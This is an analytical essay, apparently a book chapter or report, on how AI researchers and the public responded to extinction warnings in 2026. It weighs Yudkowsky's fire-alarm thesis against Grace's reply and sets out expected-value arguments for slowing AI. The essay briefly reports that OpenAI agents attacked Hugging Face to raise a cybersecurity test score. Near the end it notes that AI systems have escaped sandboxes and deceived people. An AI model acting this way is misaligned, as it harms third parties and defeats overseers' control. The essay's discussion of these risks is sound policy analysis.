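If progress keeps outpacing the panel's expectations, its members should, by their own estimates, move from the slow column of the table towards the 10% in the rapid column, even if they change their minds about nothing else. But the rapid scenario is hard to meet because it includes physical work, where fast progress in software may not carry over. The panel also does not see faster progress as entirely bad. Of the experts, 57.5% expected AI to be good for the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 42% of the public.

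### The employees' statement of July

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

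The signers asked for the means to slow down in case the world needs it. They did not ask anyone to slow down, and they did not mention extinction. Fortune described the wording as careful and slightly vague. The modest request probably helped attract signatures, as it had for the Center for AI Safety in May 2023.

Almost all of this statement's signatories came from the leading laboratories, whereas few of the pause letter's did in 2023. Amodei signed, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki and Jared Kaplan. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, also signed, although nobody from Meta's leadership had done so in May 2023. As in 2023, the list doesn't show what share of the companies' staff agreed.

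John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The Center for AI Safety had also used the phrase "common knowledge" in 2023, but about how many respected people were worried. Schulman used it about what to do, which is closer to Yudkowsky's idea of a fire alarm, although a "possible need" still falls short of agreement that it is time to act.

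Personal comments beneath the statement were often blunter than the statement itself. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the point at which AI improves itself to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote that survival would require a coordinated slowdown. Matthew Rahtz, who has spent three years at Google testing what AI can do, called the recent pace of progress a shock.

That same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, and the attack gave the statement more weight. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. He later said the world might have to "pace the rate of AI development".

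The prisoner's dilemma in that headline is a situation in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Common knowledge is not enough to end it, because a company would still gain by racing ahead while its rivals held back. The companies therefore need some way to check on each other and punish cheating. A public list of worried employees might be enough if each company would instead gladly slow down once it was sure that the others would too. The employees evidently believed that their companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, since they asked for tools.

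### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on Twitter that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, also reports his complaint that Anthropic was racing to reach superintelligence first because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory.

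Coxon's most widely read claim, in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), was that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said that many executives and senior researchers chose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he heard the same people express fear.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within an hour and a half. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Others at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible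 loss of control in the very near term.

Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC on 9 September that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction. Later that month Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, released videos in which current and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind explained their worries. In one video, the DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda said the chance of extinction was at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

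These statements sound alike, but they differ in outcome and in date:

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Hinton | 10% is reasonable | Extinction | Not given |
| Nanda | At least 10% | Extinction | Not given |
| Christiano | "Meaningful risk" | Irreversible loss of control | Very near term |

The Forecasting Research Institute cites Amodei as giving a still higher figure, a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Its source, Axios, reported the number in September 2025 as his P(doom), so it may also cover disasters other than extinction.

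In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 47% of AI authors had already put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. Hubinger's 10% estimate is unusual because it covers such a short period. LEAP's median expert put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 2%, or 5% if progress was rapid. Hubinger's estimate is at least double that 5%, for a much worse outcome and in less than half the time. Even if the panel accepted that progress would be rapid, it would therefore still be far less worried than he is.

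The panel answered in May and June, before the attack on Hugging Face, and some of its members may since have changed their minds. Hubinger also knows things about Anthropic's systems that the panel does not. But his job is to work on this danger, and people who take such jobs tend to be worried already. His knowledge and his prior worry could both contribute to the difference between his view and the panel's, and an outsider cannot tell how much each does.

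### Views long held in private

Several people who replied to Coxon said his warning was already familiar at their companies. Anna Wang, who had worked at DeepMind before joining Anthropic, called it "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone, and that his job had been to think about how to stop it. Zeteo's staff asked why it had taken them all so long to speak.

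Wang and Coxon described staff who knew that their colleagues were afraid. That is closer to an open secret than to pluralistic ignorance, in which people are mistaken about what others in their group think. Anyone who was misled was outside the companies, listening to executives who had chosen their words carefully.

The distinction matters because people in a state of pluralistic ignorance speak up once they learn that others share their view, while people who share an open secret already know this, so something else must keep them quiet. In the Palisade videos, employees said that their companies celebrated the people who built new models more than those who urged caution. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that the company had become more compartmentalized before she left in 2024, which made it harder to influence its direction. Many staff also own company shares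 that could lose value if the public became alarmed.

Pluralistic ignorance may still have played a part. People had already expressed serious worry in dozens of comments under the July statement, but few gave a probability of human extinction until Coxon and Hubinger did. Each reply made the next one less risky, as each signature had in 2023. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters, "It's on me and the rest of the field to be direct," which suggests he thought the field had not been direct.

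None of this shows how common the fear is. People who agreed with Coxon had more reason to reply than those who thought the idea absurd, and Wang's peers may not be typical of her company. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more doubtful than the others who replied. He wrote that he did not know his probabilities for "literal extinction", though he thought AI could go badly in many ways and found the pace terrifying. It was also already publicly known that some insiders were afraid, since the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement about extinction three years earlier.

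The replies count against the idea that talk of extinction is only marketing. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Zeteo asked whether they would still say so after Anthropic went public. The question is fair, but Coxon had already resigned, and a company hoping to go public gains little when its head of alignment science announces that the company has no plan for superintelligence.

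### Calls to slow down, and the objections

Two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki wrote that an all-out race looked "absurd" to anyone who understood the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), which quotes him, describes executives who wanted governments, rivals or other institutions to impose restraint on everyone.

Amodei went further on 12 September, in a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown, independent auditors and international rules (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed that progress should be slower. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei and Hassabis had said something similar at the World Economic Forum earlier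 in the year, but had doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

Of these four, only Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023. The other three now endorsed its substance, though not its six-month pause. Their companies' behaviour changed less than their public positions did. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in September, although OpenAI said it was holding back a more powerful one.

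Irving thought the companies were asking for too little. In his view, their version of pacing the frontier amounted to "don't speed up a lot", and they exaggerated how much competition trapped them in a prisoner's dilemma. He said a company that believed it was doing something very dangerous should just slow down.

Others thought there was no reason to slow down. Andrew Ng again dismissed the extinction warnings as science fiction. Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reported on 23 September that the dispute over how plausible the scenarios were had intensified since the executives' announcements. A week earlier, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) described disagreement within the industry as well. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage. China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's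 *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

Ng rejects the danger itself, but Trump's objection is about who would win a race, and someone could accept it while believing that the race might kill everybody. Opposing a slowdown is therefore poor evidence of what a person thinks about extinction, just as signing a statement was in 2023.

### A survey that is hard to interpret

On 7 November, Sandle reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. He took this as a sign that unease had spread well beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

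It is not clear who ran the new survey, how many people answered, how they were chosen or exactly what they were asked, so the result can't be taken at face value. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% of AI authors wanted slower progress. If the new result is accurate, support for slowing down has risen by at least 15 percentage points in three years, which would be a striking change.

Each of these details could change what the result means. AI Impacts told its respondents to assume that any change of speed would affect every project equally, and offered "current speed" as one of five answers. A survey that offered only "continue", "slow down" and "stop" might have found a combined majority for "slow down" and "stop" among people with the same opinions. "Frontier development" is also narrower than AI progress in general, since a researcher could want OpenAI to slow down without wanting to slow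 their own work. If the organisers recruited through safety groups, a majority would be unsurprising. Until those details are known, the survey can't be used to measure how far opinion has moved.

Another survey from the same month, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), covered people who work with AI and language technology as well as the general public. There is no sign that it is the one Sandle described. Among its practitioners, 33% had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56% of the experts in a 2025 Pew Research Center study. Among the public, the figure was 10%, compared with 17% in Pew's study. The two studies recruited different people, so the differences may not be entirely due to a change in opinion. As in earlier surveys, inaccurate information was among the most pressing concerns.

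*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper published in July that supported such limits, proposed surveying American and Chinese experts on what the risks are and how to deal with them. It predicted contradictory answers and no clear majority, but expected beliefs to converge as the risks became more apparent.

### The public, Congress and Anthropic

Many Americans were already uneasy about AI before the September warnings. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, so the polls reported after Coxon resigned don't show that Coxon changed many minds. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared eight days after the resignation. On the same day, Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate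 risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) soon described a Politico poll with a similar result. All three reports may be about the same poll, and people who said AI "could" end humanity may still have thought it very unlikely.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. People in both parties were worried, but few people thought either party would handle AI better.

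Public support for stopping AI development depends on the question asked. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. However, Common Dreams reported that in a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported a bill described as pausing advanced AI temporarily and banning superintelligence permanently. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced the bill, which would keep the pause in place until a new federal regulator set safety rules. It would define superintelligence as AI that can surpass human thinking and resist being shut down.

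Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called more generally to "pump the brakes" until there are rules to prevent grave harm, including mandatory safeguards and thorough testing, Common Dreams reported. Some of the pressure on politicians came from inside the companies. In late September, several prominent researchers, including OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, published a paper urging policymakers to look into how the industry is building self-improving models.

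As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it planned to warn potential investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Companies have legal reasons to tell investors about any serious risk they foresee, so the warning does not show how likely Anthropic thought extinction was. But Anthropic would be stating in a financial document a fear that, by Coxon's account, executives had been toning down for the press.

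## Whether disagreement bears out the forecast, and how much agreement an alarm needs

People disagree about whether events since 2017 have borne out Yudkowsky's forecast that AGI would have no fire alarm. Experts are still arguing, which is some evidence that the forecast has held. Some people think it failed in 2023, when worry about AI became respectable, and others complain that claims like his can't be tested. The underlying question is how much agreement an alarm needs.

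### Did the forecast hold?

Yudkowsky predicted that signs of danger from AI would always be open to dispute, and in September 2026 they still were. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, counted more than 150 million views of Jacob Coxon's resignation post and thought it might be the first warning about AI to reach the mainstream, which would mean the 2023 statements had not. But other journalists complained that Coxon had offered no proof, and Marcus published a rebuttal within two days. By 14 September, Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, was describing the revival of "a long-running debate", which suggests that the post had not led people to act together as a fire alarm does.

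People who voiced fears of extinction could also still be laughed at. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, recalls a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx. He asked why the people who protest against data centres had so little in common with those who fear extinction, and the audience laughed. Wennerberg believes the researchers are sincere but explain themselves badly, with some mentioning extinction as if it were a fun fact and others burying it under dry qualifications. One audience is weak evidence, but its reaction resembles the social penalty Yudkowsky predicted for speaking up.

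Barnett (2023), writing five months after the Center for AI Safety's statement, takes the opposite view in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*. He quotes the 2017 forecast and treats it as part of a wider assumption that humanity would be "asleep at the wheel". In 2023 alone, there had been two public statements, a hearing in Congress, an international summit in Britain and an executive order on AI safety from President Biden, all while AI was still fairly harmless and had barely affected the economy.

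Barnett thinks Yudkowsky went wrong because of how he imagined AGI arriving. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky described "a brain in a box in a basement", a small team whose program becomes clever enough to improve itself and then improves rapidly within weeks or hours. Nobody outside the team would notice until the end. In fact, companies released one model after another to the public, which gave people years to try them and start worrying.

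Other people also thought the events of 2023 had been an alarm. Olle Häggström, who signed the pause letter, told Analytics India Magazine that the letter had put the risk "on the public agenda", even though no pause followed. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to have been wrong, but that if concern faded after a year and dangerous AI arrived a few years later, people might dismiss it as a stale problem from 2023.

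Barnett has good evidence that people paid attention to AI long before AGI. But the events of 2023 did more to make action acceptable than to show that it was time to act, and a fire alarm has to do both. Government attention also proved easy to reverse, as when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Barnett expected rules to become stricter as AI improved, and gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models before 2035. He allowed that even if governments acted vigorously, badly designed rules might do little to reduce the risk.

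### Can anything count against it?

If every expert dispute supports the forecast, it might seem unfalsifiable. The closest published version of this complaint is about Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, not the 2017 essay. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run a company that aims to automate work, object that the book does not "present a testable theory that can be falsified with data". *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a reader's annotated response to their essay, replies that Yudkowsky's love of metaphor makes his arguments less persuasive but no less relevant.

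The complaint is weaker against the 2017 forecast, which an alarm before AGI would refute, but nine years without an alarm support that forecast only a little. Suppose you started in 2017 with a 50% chance that the forecast was right, and that if it was wrong, an alarm had a 5% chance of going off each year. The probability of nine years without one would be 63% (0.95⁹) if the forecast was wrong, compared with 100% if it was right. Your confidence should therefore rise from 50% to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.63), or 61%. Someone who thinks the alarm went off in 2023 would reject the premise that there has been no alarm.

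### Grace's reply: people do not need a fire alarm

The most detailed reply to Yudkowsky is *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. Grace agrees with about half of what he wrote and takes no position on whether an alarm will ever come, but she rejects the idea that people are waiting for one or need one.

She thinks real fire alarms are poor at freeing a group from paralysis. In a filmed rerun of the smoke-filled room experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room despite both the smoke and a ringing smoke alarm. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then responded very quickly when a person in a vest told them to go.

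This is a particular problem for Yudkowsky's explanation. Common knowledge requires each person to be sure how everyone else will take the alarm. If everyone knows that people sometimes ignore alarms, nobody can be sure that leaving won't look silly. Grace also asks what the common knowledge would be about. It can't be that there is a fire, because there usually isn't one, and it is unlikely to be that there is, say, a 1% chance of fire, because hardly anyone knows what probability an alarm indicates.

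She thinks alarms work in more ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep and make an unbearable noise. In a school or university, they mean that someone in authority has already decided everyone must leave, so going outside shows obedience and not fear. They also give cautious people something to point to besides their own judgement. Someone who gets up because of a smell of smoke may seem foolish to friends, but can check on an alarm without embarrassment.

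A little more evidence, or one more respected person who is worried, makes caution slightly easier, so caution can grow without a single event that changes everyone's mind. Grace thought many such aids to caution about AI already existed in 2021. Instead of saying "AI seems scary to me", a person could cite her survey, in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

### How groups respond without one

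Grace also disagrees with Yudkowsky about what people do when there is smoke but no alarm. In her experience, they talk about it rather than stay silent. Someone casually asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person says yes, it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. Each remark lets the next person sound slightly more worried, until the group decides whether there is a problem. Once one person has walked out, others find it easier to follow, and those outside begin to support each other.

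People can also wrongly reassure one another. Grace and some colleagues once heard a very loud bang in a foreign city. The group glanced around, joked about bombs and changed the subject, but Grace stayed worried and quietly looked it up on her phone. She thinks people joked to test whether anyone else was concerned, and relaxed when they got only more jokes in reply.

She finds the same gradual escalation in the history of other dangers. In the 1970s, a few biologists began to worry about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Other scientists opposed them to the end, but the field still held a conference at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. The bombing of Hiroshima was about as clear a signal as anyone could imagine, yet Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later. Grace admits that she doesn't know the details of that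 case and that surrendering may not be much like leaving a building.

### What the smoke-filled room shows

Grace doubts that fear of looking frightened explains the original experiment. The students who stayed told Latané and Darley that they had decided the smoke was not from a fire. Many took it for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two suspected it was a gas meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people who overheard someone having a seizure were less likely to help if they believed others could hear it too. Embarrassment is a poor explanation for this, because the others could not see them.

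The experiment also does not prove that the groups, rather than the individuals, were mistaken. A person who sees that two others find the smoke unremarkable has more evidence than someone alone. People may be too easily alarmed when alone, and the presence of others may reduce their alarm to about the right level.

Grace still thinks there is probably some bias against caution, but she thinks it comes mostly from a dislike of standing out. She expects she would find it about as hard to leave a roomful of people filling out questionnaires if hundred-dollar bills were falling past the window. Getting up also implicitly invites others to follow, and it is painful if nobody does. She calls people held back in this way "groupstruck".

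The two explanations lead to different advice. Yudkowsky tells people to act on their present uncertainty because no better signal is coming. Grace replies that someone who honestly thinks nothing needs doing about AI should not change their mind merely because there will be no alarm. She advises them to ask whether embarrassment is affecting their judgement, correct for it, and make it easier for others to admit they are worried.

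She also points out that people build fire alarms and decide in advance what everyone must do when one rings. A dean can write a dormitory's evacuation policy without looking frightened, because nothing is burning at the time. Grace suggests doing the same for AI by choosing measurable thresholds early and getting respected institutions to endorse the thresholds and the precautions that should follow.

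One reader replied that natural fire alarms can be rare and their absence still very bad, because without one there may be nothing to create common knowledge. Commenters discussing *Beyond fire alarms* on LessWrong also raised Covid-19, Chernobyl, global warming and the space shuttle *Challenger* as counterexamples to her optimism. *Challenger* is a particularly awkward case for her. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers told their managers that the cold might make the rocket's seals fail. They escalated their concern much as she describes, but the managers overruled them.

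Grace concedes that the usual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge", and suspects that people will coordinate on AI too late. Her account still describes the public warnings since 2021 better than Yudkowsky's does, because each warning made the next less daring to make. Yudkowsky's account fits experts' beliefs better, since the median estimate among AI authors was 5% both before and after the 2023 statements.

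### What people have to agree on

*AI fire alarm scenarios*, a post on LessWrong, sets the bar for an alarm at roughly 90% of AI researchers reaching a view about when AI will exceed human levels at general-purpose tasks, and thinking this risky enough that researchers should take some precautions. The post gives a 25% chance that there will be neither an alarm nor an interesting story about what prevented it, though its author says he doesn't plan to defend his numbers. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which is below 90% even leaving timing aside.

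People can have good reason to leave a building even if none of them believes it is on fire. Suppose an alarm rings in an office of 200 people, and there is a 1% chance that the fire is real. Leaving takes each person ten minutes, or about 33 hours of work altogether. Suppose also that if everyone stayed, one person would die for every ten real fires, losing 40 years of life, or about 350,000 hours. The expected loss from staying is then 1% × 0.1 × 350,000, or 350 hours, which is about ten times the time lost by leaving.

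The office workers can disagree about whether there is a fire as long as they agree that people leave when the bell rings. AI researchers have no such rule, so they could agree on a 5% risk and still argue indefinitely about what to do. Requiring near-unanimity about the danger therefore sets a higher standard than a fire alarm meets, and meeting it still wouldn't produce the agreement on action that makes the alarm useful.

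A divided field can also be a warning in itself. In the discussion of *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell argued in January 2026 that superintelligence is especially likely to arrive in a decade when AI has recently made progress that surprised almost everyone and a fair number of experts take seriously the possibility that more of the same could soon produce it. He doesn't require a majority. Expert excitement alone would be a bad guide. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Requiring surprising progress as well gives only a little protection against false alarms of that kind, because AI has had several bursts of progress that later stalled.

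### A rule for acting on a small chance

The calculation for the office uses a general rule: act when the probability of a disaster multiplied by the loss is greater than the cost of acting. Few precautions remove a danger entirely, so the probability to use is the amount by which the precaution would reduce the risk:

reduction in probability × loss > cost

To apply this to AI, suppose that a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people and that preventing each death is worth $1 million. American transport officials use about $13 million, so $1 million is cautious for a rich country. The total loss is then $8,000 trillion. Suppose also that there are two policies, both invented for this example. A safety research programme costs $0.1 trillion and removes a tenth of the risk. A worldwide halt to frontier development costs $50 trillion, a little under half of one year's world output, and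 removes half of the risk.

| Probability of catastrophe | Value of the research programme | Value of the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (concerned group, 2023) | $160 trillion | $800 trillion |
| 5% (median AI author, 2023) | $40 trillion | $200 trillion |
| 0.12% (sceptics, 2023) | $0.96 trillion | $4.8 trillion |
| 1 in 10 million (Ng) | $80 million | $400 million |

The research programme is worth its cost if the risk is at least 1 in 8,000, and the halt is worth its cost if the risk is at least 1.25%. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics and concerned group could not agree after eight weeks of debate, but both should therefore support the programme, which would be worth nearly ten times its cost even on the sceptics' estimate. The concerned group should also support the halt, while the sceptics should oppose it. Ng should oppose both the programme and the halt.

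The table treats every estimate as a probability that everyone dies. This overstates the loss, because the concerned group and the sceptics also counted a lasting collapse in their forecasts, and the AI authors' figure includes disempowerment. The costs and effects of the two policies matter more, and nobody knows them well. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* objected that even a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade doesn't automatically justify the effort, because the same resources might go to nuclear disarmament or better international relations. He also thought that some policies offered in the name of safety, such as racing China, make disaster more likely, and a higher probability of disaster would not be a reason to adopt a policy that does so.

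A pause might be such a policy. In *AI safety*, the computer scientist Aaronson wanted global coordination well before AI threatened humanity's existence, but worried about an "overhang". If researchers stopped while the ingredients for better AI kept accumulating, they might make a sudden leap when they resumed, leaving society less time to adapt.

Alarms that come too early also do harm. Frequent false alarms make people less likely to believe the next one, as Kuligowski found with real fires. Some people who wanted action on AI risk worried in 2023 that their warnings had succeeded too soon, years before AI would be dangerous. Others feared that frightened governments would rush into badly designed bans to be seen doing something.

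### Tiny probabilities and unreliable ones

A common objection to the rule is that if the loss is large enough, any probability above zero seems to justify any expense. Yudkowsky himself named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In his example, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people if you refuse. However little you believe him, he can name enough victims to make paying seem worthwhile.

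Arguments about extinction can work the same way once they count future generations. If 10 million billion people might live in the future, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves 10 million lives in expectation. By that reasoning, even Ng's estimate would justify spending a great deal, and so would many far-fetched stories about other ways the world could end.

Most of the probabilities AI experts disagree about are too high to be excluded by any sensible cutoff for ignoring small risks. The sceptics' 0.12% is about 1 in 830, while a cutoff might be one in a million. Americans buy smoke alarms even though their lifetime chance of dying in a fire is lower, at roughly 1 in 1,300. Any cutoff would also be arbitrary, and a person could evade it by dividing one danger into many smaller ones. The calculation in the table counts only people alive today, so it does not depend on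 enormous numbers of future people.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, that the probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy, is harder to answer. It is strongest when a policy makes sense at one end of the plausible range but not at the other. The hypothetical halt breaks even at 1.25%, which lies between the sceptics' estimate and everyone else's higher ones, so a government would need to know which was closer to the truth. The research programme is worth funding at every estimate from 0.12% to 20%. A government could regard all of these estimates as guesses and still fund it, unless it believed the true risk was at least ten times lower than the sceptics' estimate.

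### Two ways to combine 20% and 0.12%

A government that can't decide which experts to believe might average their estimates. The average of the concerned group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% is about 10%.

The other common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 20% becomes 0.25 and 0.12% becomes about 0.0012. The square root of their product is √(0.25 × 0.0012), or about 0.0173. As a probability, that is 0.0173 ÷ 1.0173, or about 1.7%.

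The two methods give answers that differ by a factor of six from the same pair of forecasts. The sceptics' estimates also affect the two answers very differently. Final estimates in the sceptical group ranged from 2% to 0.0001%, and the table shows the result of combining each with 20%.

| Sceptic's estimate | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 6.7% |
| 0.12% | 10% | 1.7% |
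| 0.0001% | 10% | 0.05% |

A single very confident sceptic can bring the geometric mean of the forecasts close to zero, whereas the simple average hardly changes if the sceptic says one in a million instead of one in fifty.

The better method depends on why the experts disagree. If you think only one group understands the situation but can't tell which, you have a 50% chance of facing a 20% risk and a 50% chance of facing a 0.12% risk, so your overall risk is the simple average. If you instead think both groups are making noisy estimates of the same quantity, with errors as likely to multiply the odds by ten as to divide them by ten, the geometric mean of the odds makes more sense. Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that methods based on averaging log-odds, which is equivalent, did well on forecasts of world politics, though few of those forecasts involved unprecedented disasters.

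The 2023 groups seem closer to the first case. They started from opposite assumptions about whether survival or disaster was the default, so one of them was probably using a badly mistaken picture of the world. That favours the average, 10%, but only if both pictures deserve equal weight, and the study doesn't show that they do. Giving the concerned group a tenth of the weight lowers the average to 2.1% and the geometric mean to 0.2%.

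With equal weights, the research programme is easily worth its cost under both methods. The halt is also worth its cost under both, but only narrowly under the geometric mean, where a probability of 1.7% gives it a value of $68 trillion against a cost of $50 trillion. For expensive policies, the method of combining opinions can matter as much as the opinions themselves. If the halt cost $100 trillion, a government that averaged the probabilities would support it, but one that used the geometric mean would not.

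Agreement among experts also doesn't show that a risk is high. If every expert in a second field put the risk at exactly 1%, the halt would be worth only $40 trillion to them, less than it costs. Under either method, there is more reason to act in the divided field than in the unanimous one.

### The ozone treaty

Governments have acted on a global danger while scientists were still arguing about part of it. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys ozone. The ozone layer protects people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Grace looked into the case briefly and found that the closest thing to an alarm was a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which judged that the evidence strongly supported the chemists'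 hypothesis. Bans on some uses of CFCs followed. But a smaller number of people had already been worried enough to investigate, which Grace compares to one person smelling smoke and going to look for the fire.

In 1985, British scientists reported that a large hole was opening in the ozone over Antarctica each spring. Models had not predicted it, and researchers proposed at least three explanations: chlorine from CFCs, changes in air circulation, and the solar cycle. On 16 September 1987, before researchers had settled the question, governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. American researchers were flying instruments into the hole that month. They found that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide, a product of the suspected reaction between chlorine and ozone, was abundant, and they announced their first results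 two weeks after the signing. In 1990, governments strengthened the treaty to phase out the main CFCs.

The decision rule helps explain why governments did not wait. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring more than $3 trillion in benefits. On those figures, signing would have been worthwhile even if there had been only a 1% chance that CFCs were a serious threat.

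The comparison with AI fails mainly because the evidence about ozone was stronger. In 1987 scientists still disagreed about what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, but they had already shown in the laboratory that chlorine destroys ozone, and had measured CFCs and their products in the atmosphere. Anyone with the right equipment could repeat the work. AI researchers disagree about the basic mechanism, including whether a very capable AI would try to take control. They also can't track how close extinction is by measuring something each year, as scientists can track ozone loss by measuring the thickness of the ozone layer. Experiments and incidents show that AI systems can escape a sandbox or deceive people, but researchers still have to judge what such behaviour implies about far more capable systems.

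CFCs were also easier to give up. Only a small number of companies made them, substitutes were feasible, and nobody expected CFCs to transform the economy. AI companies and their governments expect enormous gains, and each fears what a rival might do with those gains. Finally, ozone depletion was gradual enough for countries to start with a weak treaty and strengthen it as the evidence improved. LeCun expects AI to allow the same kind of correction, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the first serious failure would leave no chance for it.

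### Climate scientists agreed, and emissions rose

Climate change shows that experts can agree for a long time without enough action being taken. In a 2004 study in *Science*, the historian Naomi Oreskes examined 928 abstracts of papers on global climate change from the previous decade. Three-quarters explicitly or implicitly accepted that human activity was changing the climate, and the rest took no position.

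Cook and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in 2013, with 11,944 abstracts. Two-thirds contained no position on the cause of global warming. In 97% of the rest, the position was that humans were causing it. The well-known claim that 97% of climate scientists agree comes from this study, although Cook and colleagues counted papers rather than scientists.

Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from roughly 29 billion tonnes in 2004 to about 37 billion in 2024. They might have risen further if scientists had been divided. But governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992, before anyone had published either count of scientific agreement, and their action remained inadequate after researchers had measured the consensus.

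One reason is that the consensus was not common knowledge. In a 2017 survey by researchers at Yale and George Mason universities, only about one American in eight knew that more than 90% of climate scientists agreed. Another is that people took sides. Grace observes that worry about the climate became nearly compulsory on the political left without becoming universal. She thinks this often happens when a concern spreads. Once a concern belongs to one side, its members can speak up more easily, but other people find it harder to join them. Even people who accept the science have a reason to let others pay, since each country bears the cost of its own emissions cuts and shares the benefits with the whole world.

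That last problem applies to AI companies that say they would slow down if their rivals did. But the 97% is a poor standard for agreement about extinction from AI. Oreskes and Cook counted positions on whether humans are warming the planet, a claim about the past and present that scientists can check against temperature records, ice cores and satellite data. AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of an unprecedented future event.

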